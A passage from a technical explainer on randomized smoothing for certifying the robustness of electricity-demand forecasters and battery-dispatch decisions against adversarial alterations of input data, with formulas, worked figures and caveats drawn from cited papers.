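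The 2020 results also don't account for the strong correlation between demand in consecutive hours. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) covers correlated inputs, with an attacker who alters the whole distribution of the data. For the forecaster with the lowest error under attack, stronger correlation first raised both kinds of error and then lowered them. Making a forecaster robust could therefore increase its error on a real demand series by more or less than the table shows.

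### Getting more from the noisy copies

Trimmed averages and medians reduce the influence of extreme outputs, but they work less well when the forecasts are split between two different outcomes, such as an evening with a demand peak and one without. An average of the two would match neither. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) divides the possible outputs into regions and takes a trimmed average within each. It then selects one of these averages at random, favouring regions that contain more of the copies' outputs. The forecast keeps the peak when the average from that region is selected, but the selection adds randomness to the controller's action.

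A certificate can also use the slope of the smoothed forecast. On a test function with two flat levels and a narrow transition between them, Zhang and Frank certified an average alteration of 0.241 with the slope and 0.102 with α-trimming, for a tolerance of 0.2. When predicting the angle of a rotated digit, their method gave its best results with noise of 0.75, whereas trimming certified nothing at noise of 0.5 or more. The difference matters for long histories, which need more noise. With alterations of up to 0.15, their predictions were both certified and accurate to within 10 degrees for 95% of images, compared with 39% for trimming.

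For classifiers, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* that slopes and higher derivatives could get round the barrier in high dimensions. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) proves upper limits on how much the slope can add. Neither result settles whether derivatives can get round the barrier for forecasters, where the slope can be more useful because it describes a linear model completely.

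### Certifying the decision instead of the forecast

An operator can also apply smoothing to the forecaster and controller together. For an on/off decision, the operator runs both on every noisy copy and follows the majority. If the leading decision has a share p₁ of the copies and the runner-up a share p₂, it stays the same for every alteration smaller than

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

A vote of 90% to 10% gives a certified radius of 1.28σ. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* found that smoothing worked only modestly well on time series where the models were fragile. It therefore averages predictions over several fixed masks that hide parts of the series, which makes the votes steadier and the certificates larger. With 10 masks and 1,000 noisy copies, the classifier must run 10,000 times.

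Limits on charge and power may leave the optimiser with no feasible plan for some noisy copies, and an operator might discard those copies. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that this can invalidate the certificate. Suppose the operator discards nine copies out of ten, and 90% of the rest lead to a decision to discharge. The usual formula, applied to the remaining copies, gives a guarantee of 1.28σ. But only 9% of all copies led to that decision and 1% to the other, and using those shares reduces the guarantee to 0.49σ. The formula requires shares of all the copies because the proportion discarded can change when the attacker alters the series.

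In one of Khilji and colleagues' examples, the usual formula wrongly guarantees that the decision will not change within a distance of 0.119, when it changes at 0.1. Counting all copies guarantees 0.041. A more elaborate method, which uses a proven limit on the variation among the remaining copies, guarantees 0.095. They also tested a published classifier that discarded uncertain copies and found real label changes within the supposedly certified distance.

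Discarding copies is safe if the acceptable inputs form a convex set, meaning that every mixture of two acceptable inputs is also acceptable. This holds for the battery when the operator adds noise directly to the demand forecast, because the battery's dynamics and limits are linear. It may not hold when the operator adds noise to the history that a neural forecaster uses. Repairing the decision instead of discarding the copy is safe even without convexity, provided the operator uses the same repair rule for every series. For example, the battery's fallback rule could supply a permitted discharge whenever the optimiser fails.

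If the discharge is continuous, the operator can take the median discharge over the noisy copies. Certifying that median can give a tighter result than certifying every hour of the forecast. In the earlier smoothing example, the forecasts for each hour had a spread of 0.5, and an alteration could move each median by 0.25. If all hours moved in the same direction, the discharge of a battery that re-solves would move by 0.25, which would add at most 0.16 an hour to its cost. If the noisy forecasts are normal and vary independently from hour to hour, certifying the discharge directly lowers the movement to 0.17 and the added cost to at most 0.07 an hour. There is no improvement if the forecasts for different hours rise and fall together.

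The median discharge for one battery stays within its permitted range if every copy's discharge does, but the medians for several batteries can together break a shared limit. Suppose three batteries feed a cable that can carry 10, and the copies divide equally among the plans (5, 5, 0), (5, 0, 5) and (0, 5, 5). Each plan totals 10, but the median for each battery is 5, so the medians total 15. The operator can correct this by moving to the nearest plan that meets all the limits. If those limits form a convex set, this correction never increases the L2 distance between two plans, so an L2 bound on how far the medians move also holds for the corrected plan.
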